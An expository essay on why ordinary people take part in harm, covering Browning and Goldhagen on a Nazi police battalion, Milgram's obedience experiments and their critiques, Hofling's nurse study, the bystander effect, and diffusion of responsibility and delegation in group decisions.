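Browning gives several reasons for the killing, including racism, careerism and deference to authority, but he considers conformity vital. The battalion had to carry out the shootings even if individuals did not, so a man who declined to shoot left a horrible job to his comrades. He also seemed to condemn them. The unit was stationed among a hostile population, so a man shunned by his comrades had almost nobody else to turn to. One policeman admitted that he had not wanted the others to think he was a coward.

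Most of those who refused said they were "too weak" to kill, rather than too good to do it. This spared their comrades' feelings, but it gave the others little reason to think that anybody objected on moral grounds. The battalion may therefore have been in pluralistic ignorance. Browning says that almost all the men were horrified and disgusted at first, but they could have felt that way without believing the killing was wrong.

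#### Conviction

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued that the men killed because they believed killing Jews was right. He and Browning debated the question at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which published their speeches as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (1996). In Goldhagen's view, a violent form of antisemitism had been normal in Germany since long before the Nazis took power. He pointed out that the policemen volunteered for firing squads, sometimes in greater numbers than their officers needed, and ordered copies of photographs of the killings as mementos.

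Goldhagen also thought that the argument from peer pressure contradicted itself, because if most of the men had disapproved of the killing, their comrades would not have pressed them to take part. But the false enforcement in the wine experiment suggests that people can press others to follow a norm they reject themselves. The men also thought it shameful to leave one's share of the work to others, which was enough to create pressure even if they did not agree that the killing was just. Browning replied that many were thinking about themselves more than about the victims. One had explained that "without me the Jews were not going to escape their situation anyway".

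Goldhagen's best evidence that belief mattered comes from another group of killers, the guards who marched about 580 Jewish and 600 non-Jewish women away from the Helmbrechts camp near the end of the war. On the second day, an adjutant of the SS leader Heinrich Himmler ordered them to stop killing Jews. Over three weeks the guards still killed 275 of the Jewish women and none of the others. Pressure from fellow guards might explain why they kept killing, but not why they killed only Jews.

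To separate the effects of belief from those of circumstances, Browning looked at 14 young men from Luxembourg in the battalion, who had not grown up with the German antisemitism that Goldhagen described. According to one German witness, the Luxembourgers took part in every action after Józefów. Two of them later published memoirs that recounted every act of defiance they could think of, but never mentioned refusing to shoot Jews. Browning concludes that the Luxembourgers probably behaved like most of their German comrades. The comparison is clever, but it rests only on one witness's account and an omission from two memoirs. Luxembourgers may also have had prejudices of their own.

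Both motives probably played a part, to a degree that varied from man to man. Conviction explains the eager volunteers better than it explains those who vomited, hid or deliberately missed. Some policemen held their fire on patrol when no keen comrade was there to report them. A man who believed in the killing would have had no reason to do this, but one who feared his comrades' contempt or cared only about promotion would. These stories come from the men themselves, and Goldhagen refused to rely on such self-serving testimony unless other evidence supported it.

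## Why do people carry out orders to harm someone?

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 faced both their commander's order and their comrades' opinions, and historians cannot rerun the day with one of these pressures removed. Stanley Milgram could vary such pressures in his laboratory experiments on obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. In the best-known versions, almost two-thirds of the subjects obeyed orders to give another person what seemed to be severe electric shocks. Depending on how he changed the procedure, that share fell close to zero or rose above 90 per cent. Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed.

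### The shock experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of Milgram's obedience experiment. Forty men, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. Each met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working with the experimenter. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner". Both slips read "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role.

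The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The subject sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and had labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The experimenter gave him a real 45-volt shock to convince him that the machine worked. The subject then tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. For every wrong answer he had to give a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner, who received no shocks, gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he made no more sound. The experimenter told the subject to count silence as a wrong answer.

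If the subject hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods, always in the same order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on", then said that the experiment required the subject to continue, then that it was "absolutely essential" to continue, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the subject still refused, the session ended. The experimenter told anyone who worried about injury that the shocks might hurt but would cause "no permanent tissue damage".

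Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2 per cent of people would continue to the strongest shock. Of the 40 participants, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter or smiling. The experimenter had no means of punishing anyone who refused.

### What raised and lowered obedience

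Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. In the second, the learner protested aloud through the wall, grunting at 75 volts, demanding to leave at 150 and screaming in agony by 285. The protests hardly changed the result, and Milgram used them in almost all the later versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) confirmed the counts from his handwritten data sheets.

| What happened in the session | Went to 450 volts | Share |
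|---|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner protests aloud from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Subject must force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is the subject's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree at 150 volts | 0 of 20 | 0% |
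| An ordinary man proposes raising the shocks | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Subject chooses every shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the subject on | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| A fellow teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

With 40 people in each group, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance. When Milgram changed only the two actors, the number who obeyed fell from 26 to 20. In a run-down office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where a made-up private firm seemed to be in charge, 19 of 40 obeyed, which is little evidence that the setting made a difference. The larger differences between groups are more informative.

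#### The learner

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the learner was placed closer to the subject. Milgram listed several possible reasons in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). Subjects who can see the learner's pain may feel more sympathy and find it harder to put him out of mind. They may also be ashamed to have him watching, or see him as an ally against the experimenter. Moving the learner into the room changes all of these at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them reduced obedience.

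The learner's conditions for taking part mattered less. In one version, he agreed only if he could leave when he liked, but 16 of 40 subjects still continued to the end after he had asked to stop.

#### The person giving the orders

Subjects who chose the shock levels themselves gave less than 60 volts on average, and 38 of the 40 never went past 150. This largely rules out the idea that the experiment simply gave cruel people an excuse to hurt someone.

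Obedience depended heavily on who wanted the shocks. In another version, the experimenter called a halt but the learner insisted on going on, to prove his manliness, and all the subjects stopped. When two experimenters gave opposite orders, 18 of 20 subjects stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed, one had already stopped, and the last gave one more shock. Some tried to work out which experimenter was senior. Haslam and colleagues report that 4 of 20 subjects obeyed in the two-experimenter version because they used its second part, as the first part had ended at 150 volts.

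However, a title alone was not enough to make people obey. In one version of the experiment, the learner did not turn up, and two experimenters tossed a coin to decide who would take his place. When the loser demanded to be let out, 13 of 20 subjects ignored him and obeyed the other experimenter up to 450 volts. Milgram concluded that authority belongs to whoever occupies the commanding position, and that a very small advantage in rank is enough to confer it.

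Subjects obeyed much less often when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. Some assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. They had evidently decided that the shocks were wrong, but found it easier to lie than to refuse.

#### Other people in the same position

In a version with three teachers, two were confederates, one of whom refused to continue after the 150-volt shock and the other after the 210-volt shock. Of the 40 real subjects, 36 also refused. Some had already been thinking of stopping, but one said the idea had not occurred to him until the others did it. Most denied that the confederates' refusals had been decisive, much as Asch's subjects played down the majority's influence.

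Besides setting an example, the rebels left the subject to do all the work alone. They also stayed in the room after they quit and could watch every further shock. Either of these could have increased the pressure to stop. Peers who urged obedience made little difference, perhaps because the experimenter was already pressing the subject to continue, leaving little for them to add.

Obedience was highest when a fellow teacher pressed the switches and the subject only read out the words. Only 3 of 40 people refused to play this part. Another version suggests that this was not only because they didn't have to press the switches. In that version, the experimenter left the room, and a confederate posing as an ordinary volunteer proposed raising the shocks. Sixteen of 20 subjects refused, so the confederate took over the switches himself. Nearly all of the 16 protested, and five tried to disconnect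 the machine or physically restrained him. One threw him across the room. People are more likely to stand by while someone else does the harm if they have a small job of their own and an authority in the room approves.

#### Putting the versions together

Haslam and colleagues combined the results of 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 subjects, 323 (43.6 per cent) obeyed to the end. That figure depends on which versions Milgram happened to run, so it doesn't estimate how obedient people are in general, but it does correct the impression that a large majority always obeyed.

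They then estimated the separate influence of 14 features, eight of which had a statistically reliable link with obedience. The strongest was whether the experimenter explicitly told participants to increase the shocks. Obedience was lower when peers rebelled, when the participant was closer to the learner or had a personal bond with them, when experimenters disagreed, and when the experimenter was absent. It was higher when someone else pressed the switch.

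The eighth result was odd, because obedience seemed to be higher when a fellow volunteer gave the orders. It came from just two versions. In one, the experimenter put the volunteer in charge before leaving, and 11 of 20 subjects obeyed. In the other, the volunteer had no such permission, and only 4 of 20 obeyed. Several of the 14 features occurred in a single version, so the analysis cannot separate their effects from those of anything else unique to that version. Still, the difference between 11 and 4 suggests that a person with no rank may get others to obey by showing that someone with rank has delegated the job.

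*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how psychologists tell such stories, accepts that situations influence people but argues that Milgram tuned his procedure to produce high obedience and reported the results selectively. His book did omit five versions of the experiment, including the one with friends and relatives, but it also omitted the one in which peers urged the subject on. By the counts in *Meta-Milgram*, 41 per cent of subjects obeyed in the five omitted versions and 44 per cent in the others, so the omissions inflated the overall rate only slightly.

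### Would people still obey?

No ethics committee would now allow Milgram's full procedure, so in 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to leave. In Milgram's comparable version, about four-fifths of those who continued past that point went on to the highest voltage. Seventy per cent of Burger's subjects were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance.

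Some of Burger's subjects first saw another person refuse, but he reported that this "had no apparent effect on obedience levels" (quoted in Econlib, 2017). One ally helped Asch's subjects greatly, but Burger's result suggests that a single objector may not be enough against an order. However, Burger's procedure ended at 150 volts, so his objector had to refuse before the learner asked to leave. In Milgram's experiment, both rebels refused after the learner's request, when their reason was plain to everyone.

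Doliński and colleagues used a similar shortened procedure in Poland, with ten switches, and reported in 2017 that 90 per cent of their 80 subjects pressed all ten. Such studies show that most people will still continue past the first signs of pain when an experimenter tells them to, but not how many would continue through the screams and silence that come later in the full procedure.

#### Teaching the learner first

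Milgram's "teachers" tested and punished the learner without really teaching him, so their role was closer to an examiner's. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Doliński (2025) considered whether people who had actually taught the learner would feel partly responsible for his mistakes and be less willing to punish them. These teachers might also come to see him as a partner.

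Forty people acted only as examiners, and another 40 taught the learner before testing him. The experiment stopped at the tenth switch, and the learner never cried out to be released. Four examiners and nine teachers refused at some point, a difference too small to rule out chance. The experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, with a median of 0.5 prods compared with none for the examiners. That difference was small but statistically reliable. Together with the low obedience among friends and relatives, these results give modest support to the idea that people are more reluctant to harm someone they have a bond with.

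### Did subjects hand over their responsibility?

Milgram argued that people usually act on their own account and are restrained by their conscience, but that in a hierarchy they may enter what he called the agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. This is close to Bandura's displacement of responsibility. Milgram wrote in *The Perils of Obedience* that people in this state still feel pride or shame, but about how well they carry out their orders.

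Once in this state, people find it hard to leave. They have promised to help, and breaking off would seem rude. The shocks also increase gradually, so stopping at one switch means admitting it was wrong to press the one before. Milgram argued that hurting someone also causes strain, and that people disobey only when this strain is strong enough to overcome these ties.

One subject, whom Milgram called Fred Prozi, fits the account well. He kept protesting that he would not take responsibility for the learner. At 375 volts, with no sound coming from the next room, he asked the experimenter, "You accept all responsibility?" The experimenter said yes, and Prozi hurried through the remaining switches to 450.

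The theory also explains why people stopped at once when the experimenters disagreed, since neither was clearly in charge. It explains the telephone sessions less well, because someone who feels no responsibility for the shocks has no reason to reduce them in secret. Milgram could answer that the strain was high and the ties weak, but if both can vary freely, the theory can be made to fit almost any result afterwards.

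Milgram also asked subjects to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Subjects who had disobeyed blamed mainly themselves, while those who had fully obeyed blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that obedient subjects saw themselves as mere instruments. Grzyb and Doliński, who defend the agentic state, reply that people may have blamed themselves only when they looked back on what they had done. This is plausible, but the theory still needs evidence of how responsible people feel while they are obeying.

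#### Measuring the feeling of control

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues provided some evidence on this question in 2016. For a small gain, volunteers took turns pressing keys that could give another volunteer a real, painful shock or take away some of that person's money. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them which key to press. Each press also produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and the volunteers estimated the delay.

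People tend to perceive less time between a voluntary act and its effect than between an involuntary movement and its effect. Psychologists therefore use estimates of the delay as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. Caspar's volunteers judged the delay to be longer when they were following orders, which suggests they felt less in control. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone.

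This supports Milgram without relying on people's own explanations for obeying. But people could feel less in control of a tone and still feel just as much to blame for someone's pain. The experiment also shows that orders weaken the sense of agency, but it doesn't show that people obey because of this. Caspar's later paper on people who refuse orders, *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, treats the situation and individual differences as separate questions, and notes that researchers have already studied the situation at length.

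### Did they believe in the research?

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*) think that subjects were still using their own judgement. In their account, which they call engaged followership, subjects obey when they identify with the experimenter and his project, and refuse when they identify more with the learner. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) summarises the idea that people are willing to do bad acts that they regard as good because the acts serve a grander cause, in this case science.

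Some of Milgram's subjects talked like this. Morris Braverman, a social worker who laughed uncontrollably as he gave the shocks, said afterwards that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". The theory also fits the effect of distance, because subjects can identify more easily with a learner in the same room and less easily with an experimenter on the telephone.

#### The fourth prod

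Engaged followers should respond well to appeals to the needs of the experiment and badly to orders. Reicher and Haslam point out that the first three prods, which sound like requests or appeals, generally persuaded people to continue. The fourth, the only plain order, always led to refusal, though it should have worked best if people obey because they see themselves as instruments.

Grzyb and Doliński give two answers. First, a polite request from a superior can amount to a command, as when a manager asks, "Could you do this by Friday?" Second, the fourth prod, that subjects had no choice, was false as well as bossy, because the experimenter had already told them they could withdraw. When he told a medical technician whom Milgram called Gretchen Brandt that she had no choice, she replied, "I think we are here on our own free will", and stopped.

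The fourth prod was also tried only on the most determined subjects, because people heard it only after resisting the first three. A gentler fourth sentence might have failed with them too. A fair test would give different people different prods first. The fourth prod's failure therefore weakens the idea that people blindly obey commands, but it doesn't show that commitment to science made the earlier prods work.

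#### Other tests of commitment

In 2012, Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked social psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far subjects would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. Grzyb and Doliński object that the psychologists expected subjects in one version to identify more with the learner, yet about two-thirds of those subjects obeyed. The theory could still be right about which versions produce more obedience than others. A more basic weakness is that the raters were guessing how the subjects felt.

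A newer experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that people obey because they believe they are serving a "grander cause". Grzyb and colleagues told some subjects that the memory test was commercial market research, and they obeyed as much as subjects who thought they were helping science. Defenders of the view could reply that people may also want to help a business, but that would reduce the "grander cause" to little more than a wish to be useful to whoever is running the session.

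### Did they think the shocks were fake?

Milgram's experiments are evidence of harmful obedience only if subjects believed the shocks were real. Milgram thought almost all of them did. When he asked the first 40 subjects how painful the last shocks they gave had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14, "Extremely painful".

The writer and psychologist Gina Perry spent years in Milgram's archive at Yale and came to doubt this. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared how far subjects believed the shocks were real with how strong a shock they were willing to give. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, subjects who fully believed they were causing pain stopped at a lower shock level, on average, than those who did not.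 If belief made no difference, we would expect this in only 11 or 12 versions.

In 91 recorded conversations held straight after the sessions, most of the obedient subjects said they had carried on because they believed the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019). Perry concludes that obedience was less automatic than Milgram suggested, and that subjects used common sense.

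These findings should lower our estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger, but they have two limits. First, people who had just gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to say they never believed in the shocks. Milgram noticed that some who called the shocks painless still refused to try a stronger one themselves. Second, a subject who thought the learner was "not really harmed" may have suspected he was an actor, or may have believed the shocks hurt but trusted the experimenter's assurance that they did no lasting damage. Someone who trusted the assurance was still following an authority, and any manipulator with a reassuring manner could exploit that trust.

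Disbelief can't easily explain all of the behaviour either. A subject who thought the machine was fake had no reason to tremble, hint at the right answers or secretly press the lowest switch. Probably some subjects saw through the experiment, some were certain the pain was real, and many were unsure and found it convenient to hope that nobody was being hurt.

### What were obedient subjects actually doing?

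All three explanations rest largely on how far people went and what they said about it later. In *From legitimate to illegitimate violence*, published in *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy looked instead at whether subjects carried out the memory test properly. Petrova (2026) describes their study in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*.

Kaposi and Sumeghy used complete recordings of 136 sessions from four versions close to the standard one. For each shock, the subject had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. They counted a violation when a subject left out one of these five steps or performed it in a way that made the test pointless.

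The obedient subjects always pressed the switch, but none followed the procedure from beginning to end. On average, they broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of the shock sequences. The most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it and was bound to get another shock. Violations were rare at first, rose sharply as the learner's protests grew, and stayed common after he fell silent. The experimenter seldom corrected the subjects.

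Subjects who eventually refused broke the rules in 30.6 per cent of the sequences they completed, and several broke none before stopping. Comparing this rate with that of the obedient subjects may exaggerate the difference between the groups, because violations became common in the later part of the session, which many of the disobedient subjects never reached. Comparing both groups at the same voltages would be fairer.

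Kaposi and Sumeghy think the session had stopped being a scientific experiment and become senseless violence. By saying nothing as the test broke down, the experimenter may have made subjects feel trapped in a situation where the stated rules no longer applied but the shocks had to continue. They see this as a possible form of coercion, which would cast doubt on the idea that people obeyed willingly. They acknowledge that the tapes cannot show what anyone was thinking.

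The finding is hard to reconcile with engaged followership, because someone who cared about the research would presumably want the learner to hear the questions. It also contradicts Milgram's picture of people so absorbed in the task that they read the words with perfect diction. But stress could make even a committed helper careless, and Milgram himself noticed people reading loudly to drown out the protests. A subject who thought the experiment was staged might also rush. The recordings show that people did the part the experimenter insisted on and neglected the rest, but they are weaker evidence of why.

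#### Avoiding a scene

That pattern suggests a more ordinary motive, a wish for the session to end without a confrontation. Milgram remarked that subjects feared appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. Grzyb and Doliński cite recent work by Russell and Künstler, who treat this fear as central. In versions where people could stop without openly clashing with the experimenter, an average of 11 per cent went to the end, compared with 55 per cent where they had to defy him.

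These groups of versions may differ in other ways too. A subject who chooses the shock levels, for example, avoids a quarrel but has also received no order. Still, fear of a scene accounts for behaviour that is hard to explain with broader theories, such as why people lied on the telephone, tapped the switches as briefly as they could and stressed the right answers to help the learner. It also explains why two rebels made it so much easier to refuse, since they had already made the scene. It is less useful for explaining why people found it so hard to refuse the experimenter and so easy to refuse an ordinary man. To explain that, we still need some idea of legitimate authority, and probably some trust that the person in charge knows what is safe.

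### Do nurses follow dangerous orders?

Laboratory subjects have a strange task and nobody to consult, but in 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested an order that could plausibly occur at work. A man calling himself a doctor telephoned nurses on hospital wards and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The nurses did not know the man or the drug, and the label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules also forbade them to take such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the drug, a harmless placebo, when an observer stopped them.

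Milgram's participants were much less likely to obey when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, yet using the telephone hardly seems to have hindered this caller. One likely reason is that doctors often telephoned wards in those days, whatever the rules said, so the call did not seem unusual. An authority may not need to be present if people are used to taking orders from a distance. Hoax callers who pose as police officers or managers rely on the same habit.

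Rank and Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 with changes that made it more like normal hospital work. The order was for an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the caller used the name of a real doctor on the hospital staff. The nurses could also talk to one another. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the drug.

This doesn't show that Hofling's result was a fluke. Nurses may have become more willing to question doctors in the intervening decade, and Rank and Jacobson also changed both the drug and the chance to consult colleagues. Because they made both changes together, we cannot tell which mattered more. A manipulator would want to control both what people know and whether they can consult colleagues. An engineer who has read the test log and can ask a colleague about it is in much the same position as Rank and Jacobson's nurses. A director who wants a signature by five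 o'clock has good reason to choose a test the engineer knows little about and send the order late in the afternoon, when there is little time to ask anyone.

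## Why does sharing responsibility make harm more likely?

Being able to consult colleagues may have helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses refuse a dangerous order, but sharing responsibility with others can also make it easier to do nothing or to join in harm. Psychologists first studied this in people who failed to help in an emergency, and later researchers found something similar in people choosing whether to cause harm.

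### Failing to help

In March 1964, Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched for more than half an hour and that none had called the police during the attack. The report prompted Darley and Latané's research on bystanders, and psychology textbooks repeated the story for decades.

Much of the story of the 38 witnesses is wrong. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) compared it with the trial transcripts and other legal documents, and found no support for the picture of a crowd watching from the windows. Nobody has produced a list of the 38, and only three of the witnesses at the trial had seen Moseley and Genovese together. One of them shouted at Moseley, who ran off, and Genovese got up and walked slowly round the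 corner. Moseley then attacked her again in a stairwell, out of sight of almost all the known witnesses. Some residents later said that they or their relatives had called the police after the first attack, though these are late recollections. At least two witnesses do seem to have behaved badly enough for the prosecution to keep them out of court.

Darley and Latané's experiment does not depend on the story. They invited students to discuss personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a room. One supposed participant, actually a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so subjects could not hear the others' reactions or consult them. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each subject believed were listening.

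| Other listeners | Subjects | Reported the seizure before the voice was cut off | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column applies a formula that Darley and Latané give in a footnote. If each of *n* listeners reports with probability *P*, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. By the end of the seizure, having more listeners almost exactly made up for each one being less likely to report. In the first 45 seconds, however, a victim had about an even chance of help with one listener and no chance with five.

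The subjects who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Those who believed others were listening said this had made no difference to them.

Two of the three groups had only 13 people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the general result has held up. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants in *The Bystander-Effect*. People helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them sooner. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of confederates told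 to do nothing. A passive confederate shares the responsibility but also sets an example, so some of the effect in those experiments may be conformity.

An earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, shows that the presence of others can matter much less when the danger is greater. Participants saw a man becoming violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help her, against 6 per cent of those with company. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

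Street camera footage shows a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would. The researchers counted calming gestures as interventions, as well as pulling fighters apart, and some of the conflicts were only heated arguments.

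This does not refute the laboratory work, because the footage cannot show what the same people would have done alone. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so roughly three-quarters did nothing visible. A victim can still be quite safe in a mostly passive crowd if one helper is enough.

A falsified safety report lacks most of the features that make people intervene. Nobody is visibly hurt, no attacker is present, and the harm may be years away. The engineer's colleagues are therefore more like Darley and Latané's students than like the people in the street.

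### Joining in harm

In 1975, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested whether shared responsibility also makes people more willing to inflict pain. Their subjects supervised other people's work and punished poor decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. Subjects who shared responsibility for the punishment with fellow supervisors punished more harshly than those who were personally responsible. Hearing the victims described in degrading terms had a larger effect, and subjects who heard them described as decent people punished them mildly whether or not they shared responsibility.

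When supervisors decide a punishment together, each has less influence over it and can expect less blame. The experiment therefore does not show which of these made them harsher.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) focused on each person's influence over the outcome. They offered 124 people in Bonn a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants knew that a laboratory would gas the mouse if they took the money, and everyone had seen a video of how this was done. Another 128 people faced the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each member who agreed to the killing received €10, whatever the others did, but all eight mice would die if even one member agreed. The members chose at the same time and could not consult one another.

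Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, although they were agreeing to the death of eight mice instead of one. (The mice came from a surplus that laboratories would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved many of them. The subjects learned this only afterwards.)

All 16 groups killed their mice, mostly because of the rule that a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused to kill. If group members had behaved exactly like the people who decided alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1 per cent. The evidence that groups changed people's behaviour is the rise in the share who chose to kill, from 46.0 to 58.6 per cent, which is fairly modest and only just statistically significant.

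Falk and colleagues found a larger rise when they replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7 per cent of subjects kept €10 for themselves and gave up a €15 donation. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a €120 donation, 58.3 per cent kept the €10.

When one person is enough to cause harm, each person added to a group is another chance for something to go wrong, even if nobody's character changes. Extra people benefit a victim who needs only one helper, because any of them might help.

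### How little one refusal can matter

Suppose one vote is enough for a group of eight to cause harm. A member's refusal prevents the harm only if the other seven also refuse. If each of them independently votes for harm with probability 0.3, the probability that all seven refuse is 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of cases, the harm happens whatever that member chooses.

Suppose a member would give up €50 to save the eight mice. Deciding alone, this person refuses the €10. In the group, refusing still costs €10 but gives only an 8 per cent chance of saving the mice, which is worth about €4 to this person, so someone who cares only about the result will take the money.

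Falk and colleagues generalise this. Let *p* be the chance that a member's refusal is decisive, and *c* how bad the member thinks the harm is, in multiples of the payment. Joining in is worth 1 − *c*, because the member receives the payment and the harm happens. Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, because the member receives nothing and the harm still happens with probability 1 − *p*. Joining in is therefore at least as good as refusing when *c* is at most 1/*p*. A person deciding alone has *p* = 1 and joins in only if the harm seems no worse than losing €10. With *p* at 8 per cent, the limit rises to about €121.

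The group's behaviour can then get worse even if nobody becomes greedier or cares less about mice. If some members reason in this way and the others realise it, they might expect each member to vote for harm with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The chance of being decisive would then fall to 0.5⁷, or 0.8 per cent, and people who would give up as much as €1,280 to prevent the harm would have reason to vote for it too.

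Many subjects overestimated their chance of being decisive. Given how many group members agreed to the killing, the real chance was about 0.2 per cent, but about half of the subjects put it at more than 10 per cent. Those who thought their refusal more likely to matter were much less likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues asked for these estimates just after the decision, so some subjects may have lowered them to excuse themselves. To check this in the charity experiment, the researchers asked 87 outsiders to estimate the same chance. The outsiders' answers were similar on average, which suggests that excuses were not the main explanation.

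When the charity groups learned that somebody had destroyed the donation and then had to choose again, the share of people who took the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. Among people who decided alone, the share barely changed. In another version, group members chose one at a time and could see all the earlier choices. Of the 153 subjects whose turn came after the donation was lost, only eight turned down the money.

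### Does making no difference remove the blame?

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide huge losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that somebody else would have committed it.

If we accept the excuse in full, then when all eight members vote to kill the mice, none of them is to blame, even though all of them chose the killing. Each can truthfully say that one refusal would not have saved any mice. Each member's excuse also depends on expecting the others to behave badly, and the others have the same excuse for doing so.

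Even someone who judges acts only by their results should be careful with the argument that one refusal is unlikely to change the outcome, because a small chance of preventing a large harm can matter a great deal. In the example with 0.7⁷, a refusal saves eight mice about 8 per cent of the time, or two-thirds of a mouse on average. If a faulty pressure vessel would kill ten people, an 8 per cent chance of stopping it saves 0.8 of a life on average, which far outweighs the awkwardness of objecting in a meeting. The argument is strongest when the harm is certain to happen anyway, and people who want the money have a motive to believe that it is.

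The excuse has more force when the harm is nearly certain to happen anyway. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place and would have fewer scruples. If he was right, stopping the sales might have saved nobody. Many people would still refuse to take part in a wrong they could not prevent, because they follow a rule against it or do not want to be the one who does it. In the mouse experiment, about 18 per cent of the subjects who were sure that their choice would make no difference refused the money.

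### Passing the decision to someone else

People can also reduce their share of the blame by having someone else decide. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Employers never have to ask for a selfish decision, because they can just stop hiring generous agents. The agents, in turn, can tell themselves that they are only serving a client.

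In 2012, Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether delegation also protects people from punishment. One player could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or leave the choice to a second player who would gain just as much from the unfair one. Two other players, who got less under the unfair division, could then pay to punish anyone they chose. When the first player delegated and the second chose unfairly, the other two mainly punished the second, even though the first had made the same profit and could have guaranteed a fair result.

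In a 1991 press release from Stanford News, Bandura said that many people "intentionally diffuse or displace responsibility in ways that escape blame". The safety director could do this by asking a junior manager to "get the report over the line" without asking how. People can also hand dishonest tasks to AI systems.

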